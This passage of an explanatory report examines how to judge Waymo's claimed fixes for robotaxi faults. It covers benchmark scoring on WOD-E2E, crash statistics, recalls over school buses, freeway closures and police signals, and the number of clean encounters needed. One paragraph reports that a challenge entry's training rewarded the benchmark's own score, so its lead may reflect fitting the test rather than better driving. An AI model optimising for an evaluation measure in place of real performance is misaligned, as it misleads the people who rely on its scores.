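| The car makes hook turns correctly | Closed-loop tests, then supervised turns at junctions absent from the training data | A turn from the wrong position at a marked junction |
| The car stops before a street it should not enter | Staged floods and lane closures | A car that enters at speed |
| Remote assistants can cope with a citywide failure | A drill in which hundreds of cars request help at once | Waits longer than the limit set beforehand |
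| The company has found the local features that matter | Comparison of its list with failures during supervised driving | New kinds of failure that keep appearing |

The last claim is usually the weakest, since a company cannot list what it has overlooked. A safety case also applies to only one version of the software in one operational design domain. Waymo's school bus fault began with an update to a different part of the system.

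### Why path error misleads on rare scenes

Suppose a sofa lies in the car's lane, and the recorded driver steered 2 metres to the left to avoid it. A model that steers 2 metres to the right, into an empty lane, is 4 metres from the driver's path. A model that drives straight into the sofa is 2 metres from the driver's path, so it scores better on path error.

Waymo's researchers designed the *WOD-E2E* dataset and its scoring method partly to avoid this problem. The 0.03% in their description of the dataset is the share of miles containing any of the selected situations, not the frequency of each kind. The researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs with hand-written rules and a language model, which picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these, leaving roughly 2,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year covers about four such miles.

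The search rules included road closures, flooded roads and people in uniform directing traffic, so Waymo's researchers had identified these situations as important by 2025, the year before the company issued recalls over them.

To score a model, human raters first choose the moment in each scene that calls for a decision. They then select three possible five-second paths and grade each out of 10. They take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. At least one of the three has to be an acceptable path, with a grade of 6 or more. The model's path earns points for resembling one of these reference paths:

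score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' grade for the reference path, and r is the model's distance from that path divided by the permitted distance, measured sideways or lengthwise, whichever gives the larger r. In scenes where the car is moving faster than about 25 miles per hour, the permitted distances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds. A model within these limits gets the full grade, and one at twice the limit gets a tenth of it. Only the best match among the three reference paths counts. The final score is the average of the scores at the two times, with a minimum of 4.

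If the raters gave 9 to both ways around the sofa and 2 to driving into it, the model that steers right would now score 9. The model that hits the sofa would score 4, because that is the lowest possible score.

The table gives results from entries to Waymo's 2025 challenge.

| Entry | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language model | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model, which refines random paths step by step | 7.779 |
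| HMVLM | Vision-language model | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network that predicts the path directly | 7.543 |

Across 19 entries, path error was only loosely related to the raters' score. WayNet had one of the lowest path errors but scored worse than most entries. HMVLM had one of the best scores despite a higher path error than many.

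Another difference is that AutoVLA's reinforcement learning rewarded low path error, whereas Poutine's rewarded the raters' score itself. Some of Poutine's lead may therefore come from being trained on the test's own measure rather than from better driving.

An average of 8 can also hide many bad paths. A model that scored 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and 4, the minimum, in the rest would average exactly 8. The paths that scored 4 could include both crashes and safe choices that the raters had not graded, since both receive the minimum.

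The researchers checked their score by adding features that should help with rare scenes, such as more cameras, to a simple model. The model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. Wagner and colleagues had stronger support for their own score because they compared it with closed-loop results. Some cities appear only in Waymo's test set, so the benchmark is partly a test of how models handle new places. Waymo has not named those cities, so outsiders cannot judge how unfamiliar they are.

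### What a five-second test leaves out

The raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react, so the test does not show whether a model would have noticed the hazard in time. The model also receives the car's recent motion, which may hint at the answer. If the car is already braking, continuing to brake is often a good guess.

Five seconds is also too short to reveal some of Waymo's best-documented faults. Its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. One car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop, then moved off when it could no longer see the officer. In either case, a five-second test that began as the car stopped could have given its path full marks.

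A closed-loop test can find such faults if it lasts until the situation is over. Several of the closed-loop tests described earlier ran for 30 seconds or less, and a school bus can easily stay at a stop for longer. Engineers should also vary what happens during the wait, for example by having a driver behind the car honk or a truck hide the officer for ten seconds.

### A good average beside a repeated failure

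The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, found in July 2026 that Waymo cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. This finding carries more weight than Waymo's own figures, such as the 95% reduction in serious crashes that Rivers mentions, because the institute does not run a robotaxi business.

Over the kinds of miles in the comparison, Waymo's cars had fewer crashes on average than human drivers would have had, which is a good reason to prefer them for an ordinary trip. The total number of crashes can still rise as the cars drive more miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, although the crash rate per million miles was falling.

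But the average barely changes if the cars always fail in one rare situation. Suppose human drivers crash 4 times per million miles, so that a 68% reduction gives Waymo 1.28 crashes. The cars then start to encounter a new kind of lane closure once every million miles. They enter it every time, and one entry in 20 ends in a crash. This adds 0.05 crashes per million miles, and the reduction slips from 68% to about 67%. (Only the 68% is a real figure.)

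Many failures do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from its cars entering closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026. If a car passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, the miles it drives still count as safe driving in a crash rate.

The average also doesn't predict much about a city where Waymo has not driven, especially if that city has weather or road rules that were missing from the comparison.

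### The school bus fix

Waymo described the cause of the school bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025. Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

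The feature had existed before the release without causing this behaviour. The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the system, so testing the new prediction method alone could have missed it.

The first failure that Waymo traced to this cause was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October and sent an update to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

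In a letter that month, the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one case, a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district reportedly also held a session where Waymo could collect data on the district's buses, but this is unconfirmed.

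Stronger evidence came a year later, on 6 November 2026, when NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall's remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The remedy date was 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the update. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

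The update did not solve the whole problem, but it may have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period after the update was much longer. If, for example, 15 incidents occurred in those two months and 20 in the next eight months of school, most incidents would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped without the real counts and the number of buses that the cars encountered.

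Some of the later incidents may have had another cause. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote assistant mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, correcting the car's software would not have prevented the violation, and Waymo would also have to change what it asks its assistants or how it trains them.

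Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and pursues it. A count of how many stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they passed illegally would be better evidence.

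### The freeway work-zone fix

Waymo's cars first entered freeway construction zones in two ways, according to the report the company filed with NHTSA in June 2026. On 11 and 19 April, a total of six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

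A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such trip in May. His car sped up despite construction signs and lights, and police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its amended report to NHTSA, dated 2 July, describes a software update for 3,871 vehicles. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and prioritise these zones over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo added operational measures too, including more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway.

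Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. The nine days before freeway driving resumed left little time to gather evidence on the road, although Waymo could also have tested the update in simulation. In September it added freeway rides in Austin.

The problem then returned. Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, three days before the last three incidents, Waymo had tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

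The date of the incident that received the most attention, when three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, is less certain. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November, the day before another incident in which a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. If he is right, the Burlingame cars are among the first eight incidents, and three other cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Otherwise, the filing and the press may give different dates for the same three cars. The filing's total is 11 incidents in either case.

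On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures, according to CBS News. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then decide whether they can return.

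| Measure | Next recorded failure |
|---|---|
| Restrictions and better information about closures, from April | 18 May, seven cars |
| Software update, completed 29 June | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Tighter limits, 6 November | 9 November, three incidents |
| End of driverless freeway driving, November | None possible while the cars stay off freeways |

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and is still working on the remedy. As of early December, there were no reports that it had resumed driverless freeway driving.

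The June update may have helped despite these repeated failures, by teaching the cars to recognise some closures but not others. A ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of police cars across the road all close a lane, but they look different and require different judgements. A company that tests its fix only on the closures that caused the first recall will learn little about whether it works on other kinds.

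### The police hand-signal recall

On the day it filed the freeway recall, Waymo also recalled the same 4,488 vehicles because of how they responded to people directing traffic. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

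The car had recognised the signal correctly but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Training it on more pictures of police officers would probably not have fixed this, because the car needed to remember the instruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo said this was the only collision it had linked to the fault.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and AutoSpies. The installation ended six months after the crash and about two weeks before the recall became public, so there has been little time to find out whether the fix works.

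A good test would hide the officer for different lengths of time, since a car that stops following the instruction too soon may cause a crash. The test would also have the officer leave without giving another signal, to check that the car doesn't keep following the old instruction indefinitely, which could block the junction until a remote assistant intervenes.

### How many clean encounters a fix needs

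Suppose that, before an update, a company's cars entered one in every 2,000 closed zones they encountered. After the update, they encounter 4,000 without entering any. If the update had changed nothing, the company would have expected two failures, but there would still have been a 14% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident only that the new rate is below 3 in 4,000, or 1 in 1,333, so the old rate of 1 in 2,000 is still possible.

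To rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, the company needs 6,000 clean encounters. It needs more if any failures occur.

| Failures after the update | Encounters needed to rule out 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | about 12,600 |
| 3 | about 15,500 |

Even 6,000 encounters without a failure show only that the update probably reduced the failure rate. To show that its cars now fail less than once in 20,000 encounters, the company needs 60,000 without a failure.

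These figures hold only if every encounter is independent. But many cars pass the same closure, and if its cones are in an unusual position, several cars may make the same mistake, as may have happened on 18 May. Suppose the 4,000 encounters took place at only 200 closures, with 20 cars passing each. The company then has closer to 200 independent trials, and the software could still fail at up to 1.5% of closures.

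A fix can also look better than it is if the cars less often meet the situation it was meant to address. A fleet that stays off freeways will not enter a freeway work zone, and cars will not come across stopped school buses during the school holidays. The company therefore has to count encounters since the fix, rather than days.

Chance can also make an update seem to have worked. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad week, and the next few weeks would probably be better even without an update. The best estimate of the old rate therefore comes from the whole period before the update, including the quiet weeks.

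Simulation can quickly supply thousands more encounters, but the failure rate it produces applies to the mix of closures in the simulator. If every simulated closure has neatly spaced cones, 60,000 runs without a failure provide little evidence about how the car will handle a police car parked across a lane.

### A checklist for judging a claimed fix

1. **Cause.** Has the company explained why the failure happened, and can it reproduce the failure with the old software and prevent it with the new?
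2. **Scope.** Does the fix cover related cases, such as closures marked by police cars as well as by cones?
3. **Installation.** On what date did the last affected car receive the update? Count failures before and after that date separately.
4. **Encounters.** How often did the cars meet the situation after the update, and at how many different places?
5. **Failures.** How many did the company find by checking its own recordings, and how many did it learn of only from police, schools or passengers?
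6. **Old rate.** Are there enough encounters to rule out the failure rate from before the update?
7. **Restrictions.** Did the cars learn the skill, or are they avoiding the roads where they need it? A restriction can be a good precaution, but it is not evidence of the skill.
8. **Side effects.** Did the update make anything else worse, for example by causing cars to stop for too long?
9. **Later releases.** Does the company repeat the test with every new version, including updates to other parts of the system?
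10. **Independent check.** Can a regulator or outside researcher see the counts, including those that the company keeps confidential?
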